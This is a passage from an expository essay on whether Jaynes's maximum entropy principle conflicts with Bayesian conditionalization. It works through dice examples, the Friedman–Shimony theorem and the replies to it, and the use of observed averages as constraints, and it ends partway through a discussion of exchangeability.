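# Maximum entropy and Bayesian conditionalization: do the two rules conflict?

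## What do the two rules say, and when do they agree?

Maximum entropy and Bayesian conditionalization are two rules for using probabilities to decide how strongly to believe things. Statisticians routinely condition on their data, while physicists, ecologists and people who reconstruct images use maximum entropy to derive a probability distribution from a few known averages. The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced maximum entropy in 1957 and treated it as a companion to Bayesian reasoning. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a four-page paper with a proof that seemed to show that the two rules conflict, and people have argued about what it means ever since.

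Probability here means degree of belief. Someone who gives probability 1/6 to a six on the next roll of a die is stating how strongly she expects a six, and the number can be reasonable even if nobody ever rolls that die again. Degrees of belief have to obey the ordinary laws of probability, so none can be below 0 and those for all the possible outcomes must add up to 1. Bayesians disagree about what else rationality requires. The personalist school of the statistician Leonard Savage let two people with the same information hold different probabilities. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, insisted that the same information must lead to the same probabilities. He was therefore interested in rules like maximum entropy that could give a person her first probabilities, since conditionalization only takes her from old probabilities to new ones.

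### The two rules

An event is a set of possible outcomes. "The roll was odd" is the event {1, 3, 5}. Conditionalization applies when a person learns that some event *e* occurred, and it replaces her probability for each event *A* by her old conditional probability for *A* given *e*:

$$P(A \mid e) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } e)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(e) > 0.$$

In practice, she sets the probability of every outcome outside *e* to 0 and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1, which keeps their ratios the same. If she thought the die was fair and hears that the roll was odd, she assigns probability 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5.

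Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) starts from a different sort of information. Jaynes asked only that the information be "testable", by which he meant that for any proposed probability distribution one can determine whether or not it agrees with the information. "There is at least a 90 percent probability that the parameter exceeds 10" passes, though it reports no event. The usual case is a constraint on an expected value, meaning an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If outcome *i* has probability $p_i$ and some quantity *f* takes the value $f_i$ there, the constraint reads $\sum_i p_i f_i = r$. (The number *r* generally comes from an observed average, a step with troubles of its own.)

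Many distributions will satisfy a constraint like that. Jaynes's rule is to choose, from among them, the one with the greatest Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

which *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) describes as a measure of uncertainty about the outcome. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and it is greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. For a die that maximum is log 6, about 1.79 with natural logarithms. The rationale, as Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, puts it, is that the distribution with maximum entropy is "maximally non-committal" on whatever the evidence leaves open.

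Calculus gives the answer in a standard form. Attach one multiplier, μ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and another, λ, to the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero. The result is $-\log p_i - 1 - \mu - \lambda f_i = 0$, so the logarithm of each probability is a straight-line function of $f_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda f_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{-\lambda f_j}.$$

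*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the constraint gives $\sum_i f_i e^{-\lambda f_i}/Z = r$, which determines λ. This equation rarely has a neat solution, but a computer can solve it quickly. The solution is unique because raising λ shifts probability towards outcomes with small *f*, so the expected value falls steadily. The target *r* must lie strictly between the smallest and largest values of *f*.

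Jaynes invented the Brandeis dice problem as a simple illustration of maximum entropy, as van Enk (2014) recounts in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*. The problem is to assign a probability to each face of a die when only its expected score is known. If the expected score is 3.5, λ is 0 and every face gets 1/6. If it is 4.5, λ is about −0.371 and higher faces get higher probabilities. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, works through the problem for an expected score of 5, which favours the high faces more strongly.

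| Expected score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | 1.79 |
| 4.5 | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 | 1.61 |
| 5 | .021 | .039 | .072 | .136 | .255 | .478 | 1.37 |

The constraint fixes only the expected score, yet maximizing entropy makes each face in the 4.5 row 1.45 times as probable as the next lower face. Other distributions also meet the constraint. Putting half the probability on 4 and half on 5 gives an expected score of 4.5, but the entropy is only 0.69, and someone who adopted that distribution would be ruling out four faces on no evidence.

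Shannon entropy has a built-in preference for the uniform distribution, which is awkward for anyone who starts somewhere else. Consider the total of two fair dice. The totals run from 2 to 12 with probabilities from 1/36 up to 6/36 and back down, and the expected total is 7. Somebody who holds those probabilities and then hears that the expected total is 7 has learned nothing. Yet if she maximizes the entropy over the eleven totals subject to that constraint, she gets 1/11 for each, and throws away what she knew. The remedy is relative entropy, which measures how far a new distribution *p* departs from an old one *q*:

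$$D(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

*D* is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* and *q* are the same. Relative-entropy updating (ME) moves from *q* to the distribution with the smallest *D* among those that satisfy the new constraint. The solution is the earlier one with the old probabilities as weights, $p_i = q_i e^{-\lambda f_i}/Z$, so the person with the two dice keeps the probabilities she had. When *q* is uniform over *n* outcomes, *D* equals log *n* minus the entropy of *p*, so ME and MaxEnt pick the same distribution.

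### Events and constraints

Conditionalization takes an event as input, while maximum entropy takes a constraint. An event is a set of outcomes, so one look at the die shows whether it occurred. A constraint picks out a set of distributions. In Yu's examples, a person who thinks a die is fair and learns that the roll was odd can condition on that. If she learns instead that the die is biased so that the expected score is 5, she has nothing to condition on, because no set of faces amounts to "the expected score is 5". That claim can be true when the roll is 2 and false when the roll is 5.

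Translating in the other direction, from events to constraints, is easy. The indicator of *e* equals 1 on outcomes in *e* and 0 elsewhere, so its expected value is the probability of *e*. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) uses this fact to write statements about probabilities as constraints on expected values. For example, "*e* occurred" becomes the constraint that the indicator of *e* has expectation 1. MaxEnt can therefore take any input that conditionalization can, and we can ask whether the two rules then give the same answer.

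The two rules sometimes agree. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld gives one set of cases in Result 1 of *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986). Conditionalization and MaxEnt coincide if the Bayesian starts from a uniform distribution and every constraint gives some indicator an expectation of 0 or 1. This result rests on a test that also covers other constraints. Let *P* be the MaxEnt distribution for the old constraints, and let $P_e$ be *P* conditioned on an event *e*. Adding *e* to the constraints and maximizing entropy again gives $P_e$ exactly when $P_e$ still satisfies the old constraints.

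Half of the proof is immediate, because the fresh MaxEnt answer satisfies every constraint on the list, including the old ones. If $P_e$ violates any of these constraints, it cannot be that answer.

For the other half, take any distribution *Q* that satisfies the old constraints. The logarithm of *P* is a straight-line function of *f*, and *f* has the same expected value under *Q* as under *P*, so log *P* has the same expected value under both. It follows that $D(Q, P) = H(P) - H(Q)$. Among distributions that meet the old constraints, then, the one with the most entropy is the one closest to *P*. Now consider all the distributions that give *e* probability 1, whether or not they meet the old constraints. For each of these,

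$$D(Q, P) = D(Q, P_e) - \log P(e).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *Q*, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *Q* is $P_e$. So $P_e$ is the closest of these distributions to *P*. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) also prove this for general probability spaces in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*. If $P_e$ also meets the old constraints, it is the closest to *P* among the distributions that do, and therefore has the most entropy among them.

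Seidenfeld's restricted case always passes the test. Constraints that set indicators to 0 or 1 only restrict the outcome to some set, and *P* is uniform on that set. Conditioning on *e* can only remove outcomes from the set, so the earlier constraints still hold.

### The odd face

With an expected value among the constraints, the test usually fails. Suppose the only constraint is that the expected score is 3.5, so that each face has probability 1/6, and then comes the news that the face is odd. Conditioning gives

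$$(1/3,\ 0,\ 1/3,\ 0,\ 1/3,\ 0),$$

which has an expected score of 3. The old constraint is broken. Now keep it, add the constraint that "odd" has expectation 1, and maximize entropy. The exponential formula makes the probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 proportional to 1, *y* and *y*², and an expected score of 3.5 requires $3y^2 - y - 5 = 0$, so *y* is about 1.468. The result is

$$(.216,\ 0,\ .318,\ 0,\ .466,\ 0).$$

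With the six gone, the five has to carry extra weight to hold the average up.

The two rules disagree on most events, not only on "odd". A die has 63 non-empty events, and the rules agree on just seven, those for which conditioning leaves the expected score at 3.5: the pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4}, the complements of those pairs, and the trivial event that some face came up. For another 42, including "odd", they give different answers. For the remaining 14, MaxEnt with both constraints has no solution. For example, no distribution on the faces 1, 2 and 3 has an expected score of 3.5, but conditioning on those faces gives each a probability of 1/3.

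The example has been in circulation for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* gives a version with even faces and credits it to Seidenfeld in 1979. In a comment on the philosopher David Corfield's blog post *Conditionalization as I-projection* (2006), the mathematician John Baez suggested that when two sensible procedures disagree, they are probably answering different questions. In one, a person is sure that the die is fair and hears how a single roll came out. In the other, she doubts that the die is fair and hears that, in general, its mean score is 3.5 and it lands only on certain faces. Corfield gave the example of a die whose mean is 5.9 and whose next throw is either 1 or 5. Both can be true, but they cannot both be constraints on a single distribution for that throw, since no mixture of 1 and 5 averages 5.9.

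Jaynes's 1968 example fits this reading. He considered an impurity atom that could sit at any of a row of sites in a crystal. Past measurements gave an average of 0.3 for a certain cosine of the atom's position, and he used MaxEnt to turn that figure into a probability for each site. He then supposed that someone fires neutrons at the crystal, and used Bayes' theorem to condition on the number reflected. By his formulas, a single reflected neutron lowers the expected cosine from 0.3 to about 0.15. Jaynes did not adjust it back to 0.3. The old average constrained only the starting probabilities, so the posterior did not have to match it.

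So learning that the face is odd doesn't by itself show that MaxEnt is incoherent. Seidenfeld's version of the example also needs the premise that the old constraint stays in force after the new event, and for a single roll that premise looks wrong. But the example does expose a gap in MaxEnt, which takes a list of constraints as given and doesn't determine which of them to drop when new information arrives. The order of the information can also matter, a possibility that bothered Baez. Suppose someone updates by relative entropy one step at a time and enforces only the latest constraint. If she hears "expected score 3.5" first and "odd" second, she ends with probability 1/3 on each odd face. If she hears them in the other order, she ends with (.216, .318, .466) on faces 1, 3 and 5.

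Conditionalization doesn't have this difficulty, because everything a person learns is an event that keeps probability 1 from then on. If someone can learn that the expected score is 4.5, she could presumably have wondered about it beforehand and given it some probability. No set of the six faces expresses that proposition, but Yu points out that one can extend the space of possibilities, in infinitely many ways, so that the new information does correspond to an event. The two rules might therefore be reconciled if the constraint is an event in some larger space and the MaxEnt distribution is just the result of conditioning on it.

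## Can the maximum entropy answer be reached by conditioning on the constraint?

Friedman and Shimony tested this idea in their 1971 paper. They considered a physical system that can be in any of *n* states, with energies $E_1, \dots, E_n$. Someone who knows only this list has what they called background information, *b*, and MaxEnt gives each state probability 1/*n*. If she then learns the proposition $d_r$, that the expected energy is *r*, MaxEnt gives state *i* the probability $e^{-\beta E_i}/Z$. This is the formula from the dice problem with β in place of λ. Physicists use the same distribution for a system in equilibrium with a large heat reservoir, where β is the inverse of the temperature.

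Now suppose that she gets from the old probabilities to the new ones by conditioning on $d_r$. By the ordinary laws of probability, her old probability for each state must then be the average of the new ones she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each value of *r* is:

$$\frac{1}{n} = \sum_r P(d_r \mid b)\, \frac{e^{-\beta_r E_i}}{Z_r} \qquad \text{for every state } i.$$

(If *r* can vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral and nothing else changes.) Friedman and Shimony proved that this equation holds only if she was certain all along that *r* would equal the plain average of the *n* energies. At that value β is 0, so the temperature is infinite. A person who knows only a system's energy levels therefore has to be certain that it is in equilibrium with an infinitely hot reservoir. Friedman (1973) restates the result this way in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to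 Gage and Hestenes*.

### The proof on a three-sided die

Take a die with faces 1, 2 and 3. Under the constraint that the expected score is *r*, MaxEnt makes the three probabilities proportional to 1, *x* and *x*², where *x* depends on *r*. Face 2 therefore gets

$$\frac{x}{1 + x + x^2} = \frac{1}{1/x + 1 + x}.$$

For positive *x*, *x* + 1/*x* is at least 2, because $x + 1/x - 2 = (x-1)^2/x$. It equals 2 only when *x* is 1, and then *r* is 2. Face 2 thus gets 1/3 if *r* is 2 and less than 1/3 otherwise. If she was going to condition on *r*, her starting probability for face 2 had to be the average of these values, weighted by her probabilities for *r*. That average can be 1/3 only if the values below 1/3 have no weight. So if her starting probability was 1/3, she must have been certain that *r* was 2.

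| What she believes about *r* | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| *r* = 1.5 | .616 | .268 | .116 |
| *r* = 2.5 | .116 | .268 | .616 |
| 1.5 or 2.5, equally likely | .366 | .268 | .366 |
| anything from 1 to 3, uniformly | .382 | .236 | .382 |

The discrepancy can be very small. If she is 99 percent sure that *r* is 2 and splits the rest between 1.5 and 2.5, the average for face 2 is .3327. The theorem still excludes this case because it requires exact equality, but the two rules almost agree for someone who is nearly certain of *r*. They also agree on a coin. If heads scores 1 and tails 0, the constraint makes the probability of heads equal to *r*, and *r* can average 1/2 even when she is quite unsure of its value. The discrepancy arises only with at least three outcomes, where one can lie between the others.

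The 1971 proof also used a middle outcome, assuming that some state's energy exactly equals the average energy $\bar E$. That state's probability is 1 divided by the sum of $e^{-\beta(E_j - \bar E)}$ over all $n$ states. Since $e^u$ is at least $1 + u$, and the deviations from the average cancel, the sum is at least $n$. The probability is therefore at most $1/n$, with equality only at $\beta = 0$. But an ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots, so a critic could have hoped that the theorem held only for specially chosen energies.

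Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) removes the assumption in a short appendix, requiring only three or more distinct energies. Replacing $E_i$ with a variable *E* turns the right-hand side of the equation above into a curve. Each term with β different from 0 bends upwards, and so does the whole curve, unless β is certain to be 0. A horizontal line can cross a curve of that shape at most twice, but the equation requires the curve to have height 1/*n* at three or more energies, so β must be certain to be 0. On an ordinary die, for instance, an even mixture of the MaxEnt distributions for expected scores of 2.5 and 4.5 gives the faces probabilities of .201, .159, .140, .140, .159 and .201, rather than 1/6 each.

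### The exchange of 1972 and 1973

Nobody found a mistake in the algebra. The replies either said that the conclusion was harmless or disputed what $d_r$ meant.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, thought the theorem was harmless. They took seven states with energies 1 to 7 and plotted how the MaxEnt probabilities change with the expected energy. The distribution is uniform when the expected energy is 4, so "The expected value is 4" leads to the same probabilities as "I have no reason to choose one value over another". They concluded that the two statements mean the same thing. On this view, the theorem just confirms that MaxEnt is consistent with Bayes' theorem.

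Friedman answered that the two statements are equivalent only for somebody who already accepts MaxEnt, which was the point in dispute. This seems right, because a distribution with half its probability on energy 1 and half on energy 7 has an expected value of 4, yet a person who held it would have excellent reasons to choose some values over others. Friedman also thought that using the constraint as Jaynes does requires positive information that fixes the expected value at 4, whereas the other statement means that one has no information beyond the list of states.

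He added that the difficulty had never been that two statements lead to the same distribution. On Tribus and Motroni's own graph, information about the expected energy can never raise the probability of the state with energy 4, and almost any such information lowers it. If a Bayesian knows that new information may lower a probability but cannot raise it, the probability is already too high.

Suppose the owner of the three-sided die knows that tomorrow she will hear either that *r* is 1.5 or that *r* is 2.5. Today she values a ticket that pays a dollar on face 2 at about 33 cents, but tomorrow she will value it at about 27 cents, whichever she hears. If she trades at her own prices, she will buy the ticket today and sell it back tomorrow at a loss of about 6 cents, which she can predict today. If she might also hear that *r* is 2, she will sometimes break even but never profit.

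Gage and Hestenes, whose reply Friedman quotes, argued that the background information already settles the expected energy. If every state has probability 1/*n*, the expected energy is the plain average of the energies. They took this to mean the same as saying that $d_r$ has probability 1 when *r* equals that average. If so, the certainty that Friedman and Shimony found absurd only restates the result of this calculation.

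Friedman accepted the arithmetic but rejected the rewriting. Someone can have an expectation of 3.5 for a die without being certain that 3.5 will still be the right expectation once more evidence is in, and anyone whose starting distribution is tentative will give that a probability below 1. He also pointed out that conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so if $d_r$ were certain for the average value, it is hard to see how evidence could ever establish a different one. Jaynes's method could then not use a measured energy that differed from the average.

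Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of $d_r$. If "the expected energy is *r*" describes the person's present distribution, Gage and Hestenes are right that she can work out whether it is true. But then a different value of *r* isn't information about the system, and she couldn't learn it. If it describes the distribution she ought to have after more evidence, or some physical fact such as the temperature, she can be unsure about it, and the theorem applies. Friedman and Shimony had defined $d_r$ as evidence about the "posterior" expected value and admitted that the definition was not entirely clear.

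Friedman thought the lack of clarity counted against MaxEnt, since no finite amount of evidence fixes an expected value at a single number. He showed that using a range of values, which might be more realistic, makes no difference. If the range includes the plain average, the distribution with the most entropy is the uniform one. If it doesn't, the distribution with the most entropy has its expected value at whichever end of the range is closer to the average. On the three-sided die, "the expected score is between 2.2 and 2.8" gives the same answer as "the expected score is 2.2", namely (.238, .323, .438), so the probability of face 2 is again below 1/3. The only way to avoid this is to be certain in advance that the range will include the average, and then the evidence never changes the probabilities.

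Hobson, who had written a book on statistical mechanics, defended the certainty. His 1972 paper, as Shimony reports it, applied MaxEnt to whole sequences of trials rather than to one trial. With no information that links the trials, MaxEnt makes them independent, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members. By the law of large numbers, the long-run average score of a die is then 3.5 with probability 1. If the die turns out to be loaded, Hobson said, the prediction was wrong because the data were incomplete; an inductive prediction can be "certain" relative to some data and still fail.

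Shimony replied by considering where the die's centre of mass might be. The background information implies that it is somewhere inside the die. If it is nearer one face, the opposite face will come up more often, and for most positions the long-run average won't be 3.5. Hobson's conclusion therefore gives probability 0 to most of these positions. That is a strange belief for someone who doesn't know where the centre of mass is, especially a follower of Jaynes, who wanted probabilities to reflect ignorance.

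The Friedman–Shimony theorem makes no assumption about whether trials are linked, and Shimony's appendix extends it to the ordinary die. It would therefore still apply if Hobson answered that repeated throws of the same die are linked and so fall outside his own theorem. Shimony then considered the case where we aren't told whether the trials involve the same object. He observed that a link is then neither given nor ruled out, yet Hobson's rule makes it nearly certain that there is none. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already studied and rejected a rule that multiplies probabilities in this way, under which the probability of another six stays at 1/6 even after a thousand sixes in a row.

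Shimony's reply is good, though it works better against Hobson than against Jaynes. Someone could apply MaxEnt only to single throws and never adopt the independence assumption. But she would still have to state her attitude toward $d_r$ before she learns it.

### Is a constraint something one can condition on?

In a long 1978 survey of maximum entropy, Jaynes replied that Friedman and Shimony's constraint propositions were ill-defined, and he distinguished testable information from the events on which a person can condition. In his view, a constraint isn't an event, so $P(d_r \mid b)$ has no meaning and the averaging equation can't be applied.

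This does block the theorem, which needs those probabilities, but it is unclear whether anyone who uses MaxEnt can do without them. A physicist gets an expected value from a colleague's report, say, or from a thermometer reading that she turns into a constraint. The report and the reading are events, and she can assign them probabilities in advance. If she plans to respond to each possible reading by adopting the MaxEnt distribution for the corresponding *r*, then the argument about the 33-cent ticket applies, with readings in place of constraints. Jaynes's distinction between MaxEnt and conditioning doesn't explain why someone who can foresee the results of MaxEnt should accept that her probability for face 2 can only go down.

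She might be content if she used MaxEnt only once, to set her first probabilities, as Jaynes did with the crystal in 1968. Then she would have no earlier probability of 1/3 to conflict with the new one. But she couldn't also use MaxEnt before the constraint arrives, to assign 1/3 to each possibility out of ignorance, and then treat the constraint as something she has learned since.

Jaynes defended maximum entropy again in *Some random observations* (1985), describing it as a model of the common-sense way people draw inferences in everyday life. He blamed conventional training in statistics for "conceptual hangups", said that beginning students had no difficulty with the method, and expected the difficulties in the literature to disappear by themselves in time.

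That diagnosis doesn't fit Shimony very well. He opens his own assessment from the same year, reprinted as *The status of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1993), by agreeing with Jaynes that probability in inductive inference is a matter of reasonable belief. He reads *P*(*h* | *d*) as the reasonable degree of belief in *h* if *d* is the total evidence, which is not an orthodox statistician's view. The two men disagree about whether the constraint can be conditioned on. If "the expected energy is *r*" can be somebody's evidence, as MaxEnt seems to assume, then on Shimony's reading it can be conditioned on like any other evidence, while Jaynes needs it to be a kind of evidence that can't be.

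Shimony was also more conciliatory than his reputation as a critic suggests. He said his group was trying to find the tacit assumptions of maximum entropy, and so to determine when people may legitimately use it. The theorem suits that purpose better than a charge of outright inconsistency, because it identifies a set of beliefs that nobody can hold together but leaves open which of them to give up.

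### Knowing nothing and knowing a little

In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012), a physicist who defends entropy methods, is willing to give *r* a probability distribution and average over it, unlike Jaynes. He agrees that the result is biased against face 2. In his view, the mistake comes earlier, when people treat the averaged distribution and the uniform one as two descriptions of complete ignorance.

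He sorts constraints by whether one knows that the quantity *f* is relevant to the problem, and whether one knows its expected value.

| Type | Is *f* known to be relevant? | Is its expected value known? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | Impose the constraint |
| B | yes | no | Leave the value free and estimate it |
| C | no | yes | Impose it, with no guarantee of good predictions |
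| D | no | no | Ignore it |

Type B is the usual situation in physics. If a gas is in thermal equilibrium, the expected energy is the relevant quantity, but nobody knows its value. MaxEnt then gives a family of distributions, one for each temperature, and the physicist finds the temperature with a thermometer or by Bayesian estimation from other data. Someone who knows nothing about the system doesn't know that it is in equilibrium, or even that it has a temperature. Her situation is type D, and she should use the uniform distribution.

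Caticha supports this with an argument from symmetry. Someone who knows nothing about a three-sided die should treat its faces alike, but averaging over the expected score gives face 2 a lower probability than the others. This happens because the score was chosen as the quantity to constrain. If face 1 instead scores 2, face 2 scores 3 and face 3 scores 1, the same procedure gives the lowest probability to face 1, which now has the middle score. A person who knows nothing about the die has no reason to prefer either labelling. So if she averages over the expected score in particular, she must think she knows something about the die.

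None of this refutes the theorem. Caticha himself derives its conclusion, that the two assignments can be equal only if *r* is certain to be 2, but he denies that they should be equal. A person in situation B who doesn't know *r* should start from something like (.382, .236, .382). She can then condition on *r* coherently, because the average of her possible new probabilities equals her starting probabilities. She has given up the uniform starting point, one of the things Friedman and Shimony showed she could give up.

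This account is convincing for thermodynamics, and it eliminates the infinitely hot reservoir. But it limits what MaxEnt can do by itself. Maximizing entropy determines the distribution for each value of *r*. The starting probabilities in situation B also depend on how likely she thinks each value is, and neither entropy nor the constraint determines that. The .236 in the table came from spreading *r* uniformly between 1 and 3. If she thinks 1.5 and 2.5 are the only possibilities, the figure is .268.

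Type C is harder to fit in. Someone who knows nothing about the die gives each face probability 1/3, as type D requires. She then learns that the expected score is 2.5, but not that the score is relevant to anything. Caticha advises imposing the constraint, which lowers the probability of face 2 to .268. Any other expected score except 2 would also have lowered it. This looks like the original paradox, and the distinction between B and D doesn't remove it.

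The symmetry argument offers a partial way out, although Caticha doesn't take it this far. Perhaps she could have heard about the expected value of a relabelled score instead. Rotating the numbers gives three labellings, and each face has the middle score in exactly one of them. If the news is equally likely to be about any of the three, and she has the same spread of opinion about the value in each case, her possible new probabilities average 1/3 for every face, without her having to be certain of any expected value.

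This works only while she doesn't know which labelling the news will be about. Suppose someone tells her that a report on the ordinary expected score is coming. To stay coherent, she must lower her probability for face 2, to .236 if she spreads *r* uniformly, before she hears any number. That would be reasonable in situation B, where she learns something about the die when she learns that the score is the relevant quantity. Here she has learned only what the next report is about, and it is hard to see why that should make a 2 less probable.

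Caticha considers type C uncommon because people rarely receive expected values directly. They usually have a sample average, which he insists is different from an expected value.

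## May an observed average be used as an expected value?

Jaynes's own statement of the dice problem gives an observed average, not an expected value. In his 1978 wording, quoted in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (Neapolitan and Jiang, 2014), somebody tosses a die *N* times and reports only that the average score was 4.5, rather than the 3.5 we would expect from an honest die. Jaynes asks what probability each face should have on the next toss. To use MaxEnt, he has to turn the average of *N* past tosses into a constraint on the distribution for a future one. He was open about this step, offering his solution, as van Enk reports, "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint".

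Uffink (1996), in *The Constraint Rule of the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argues that the constraint rule, which sets the expected value equal to the observed average, is crucial to whether MaxEnt conflicts with conditionalization. MaxEnt doesn't supply this rule, since it applies only once there is a constraint. "*N* tosses averaged 4.5" is an event that anyone can check by adding up the scores, and a person who has probabilities for sequences of tosses can condition on it. Jaynes's reply to Friedman and Shimony, that a constraint isn't the sort of thing one conditions on, therefore doesn't apply to his own example.

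### The case for the constraint rule

For long runs the rule looks harmless. If the tosses are independent and the die doesn't change, the law of large numbers makes it very probable that the average is close to the die's true expected score. Jaynes wanted more than this, and in 1978 he argued that the rule is always justified. Suppose the distribution has the exponential form from MaxEnt, with λ unknown. If the *N* observed values of *f* average $\bar f$, the probability of the whole sequence is

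$$\left(\frac{e^{-\lambda \bar f}}{Z}\right)^{N}.$$

The λ that makes the observed data most probable is the one for which the expected value of *f* equals $\bar f$, so the constraint rule gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ.

Uffink judges the argument unsatisfactory, and Caticha, who is on Jaynes's side about most things, calls its conclusion "doubly wrong". One mistake is that it leaves out the prior for λ. Someone who includes the prior, $p(\lambda)$, and looks for the most probable λ after *N* observations gets

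$$\langle f\rangle = \bar f - \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial \log p(\lambda)}{\partial \lambda}.$$

The correction disappears as *N* grows, but it can be large in a small sample. For a three-sided die and a bell-shaped prior for λ, centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, the formula gives an expected score of about 2.36 after four tosses that average 2.5. After a hundred tosses with the same average, it gives 2.49.

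Caticha's other objection is that the exponential form comes from assuming that *f* is the relevant quantity, although the data don't determine which quantity is relevant. Someone who has the individual results can average the scores, their squares or their cubes. Suppose four tosses came out 1, 3, 3, 3. The average score is 2.5 and the average squared score is 7. If she imposes both as expected values, the only distribution that satisfies them is (.25, 0, .75), so she gives a 2 probability zero after only four tosses. If she imposes only the average score, she gets MaxEnt's (.116, .268, .616).

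Uffink's more general point is that people can build constraints from the same data in several ways, and that MaxEnt then gives very different probabilities. For example, a cautious person might require only that the expected score lie within 0.4 of the observed 2.5, which is roughly one standard error for four tosses. As Friedman showed, MaxEnt selects the value in that range nearest to 2, which is 2.1, and so gives the probabilities (.285, .331, .385). These are far from the usual answer, and the entropy principle doesn't favour either way of building the constraint.

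In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Cheeseman and Stutz (2005) try to repair the usual rule. They report that Jaynes suggested three ways to treat the uncertainty in a measured average: ignore it, add a constraint on its variance, or generalize the method, which he dismissed as ad hoc. They generalize it by treating each MaxEnt probability as a function of the expected score, putting a probability density on that score, and deriving the resulting density for each probability. This does represent the uncertainty left by a small sample, but the Friedman–Shimony problem remains. On the three-sided die, the function for face 2 peaks at 1/3, so the density for face 2 lies entirely at or below 1/3, however uncertain the score is.

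### A toss from the sample and the next toss

A person could also condition on the average directly instead of using the constraint rule. The simplest way is to treat every sequence of tosses as equally probable. Four tosses of a three-sided die have 81 possible sequences, and ten of them total 10, for an average of 2.5. Four of the ten contain one 1 and three 3s, and the other six contain two 2s and two 3s. If she picks one of the four tosses at random, her probabilities for its face are (.1, .3, .6). MaxEnt with an expected score of 2.5 gives similar probabilities, (.116, .268, .616). With twelve tosses and the same average, conditioning gives (.109, .282, .609), which is closer to the MaxEnt result.

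The agreement comes from counting. The number of sequences in which the faces occur with frequencies $f_1, f_2, f_3$ is

$$\frac{N!}{(Nf_1)!\,(Nf_2)!\,(Nf_3)!} \approx e^{N H(f)},$$

apart from factors that grow much more slowly. A small advantage in entropy therefore becomes an enormous advantage in numbers when *N* is large. Among long sequences with a given average, almost all have frequencies close to the MaxEnt distribution. Jaynes used this as an argument for MaxEnt in 1982.

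Van Campenhout and Cover proved a general version, the conditional limit theorem, in 1981. If the tosses are independent with probabilities $q_i$ and we condition on the average of *f* being *r*, then as *N* grows, the probability that the first toss was *i* approaches $q_i e^{-\lambda f_i}/Z$, with λ chosen so that the expected value of *f* is *r*. Relative-entropy updating gives the same answer. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) unifies the theorem with Jaynes's counting argument and makes precise how close the conditioned and the entropy-maximizing distributions are. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions* (2019) uses the theorem to compute limits of conditional probabilities.

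In 1985 the philosopher Brian Skyrms used this connection to present MaxEnt as a special case of conditionalization. In the larger space of long sequences of tosses, "the average is 2.5" is an event, and conditioning on it gives the MaxEnt distribution for one toss in the sequence. The two rules might be reconciled in a larger space of this kind.

The Friedman–Shimony theorem still holds there. When every sequence is equally probable, the average of a long run is almost certain to be close to 2, as the theorem requires. With only four tosses she can be quite unsure of the average, but then the conditional probabilities don't exactly match MaxEnt's. Averages of 1.75, 2 and 2.25 each raise the probability of face 2 for a toss in the sample to roughly .37, and these increases offset the decreases from more extreme averages. MaxEnt never raises the probability of face 2, so its decreases are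 not offset.

But Jaynes asked about the next toss. If all sequences are equally probable, the tosses are independent, so the first four give no information about the fifth. Each outcome of the fifth toss still has probability 1/3, and would even after a million tosses that averaged 2.5. So the probability model that leads to MaxEnt for a toss in the sample makes it impossible to learn anything about the next toss from that sample.

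Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, calls these questions retrodiction and prediction, and complains that people who use MaxEnt rarely make clear which they are answering. He says many derivations, including van Campenhout and Cover's theorem, deal only with retrodiction. In a small sample, MaxEnt can fail at both. Suppose two rolls of an ordinary die average 5. Neither roll can have been a 1, 2 or 3, because the other would then have to be more than 6, yet MaxEnt gives those faces a combined probability of about .13. It also gives a probability of .478 to a six on the third roll. Porta Mana would still say 1/6, which seems right after only two rolls.

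Physicists often want retrodiction. A molecule in a gas with a known total energy is like a toss from a sample with a known total. In his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that the MaxEnt distribution has exactly the form that Boltzmann's approach gives for a small part of a large system in equilibrium. A physicist can then get the answer by conditioning on the total, without assuming that an average from one set of molecules is the expected value for another.

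### Learning about the die

To learn about the next toss from earlier ones, a person has to think that they have something in common. The usual way to express this is to make the tosses exchangeable, so that the probability of a sequence depends on how often each face occurs and not on the order. If the sequence could go on forever, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's says that her probabilities must have the form

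$$P(k_1, \dots, k_N) = \int q_{k_1} \cdots q_{k_N}\; p(q)\, dq .$$

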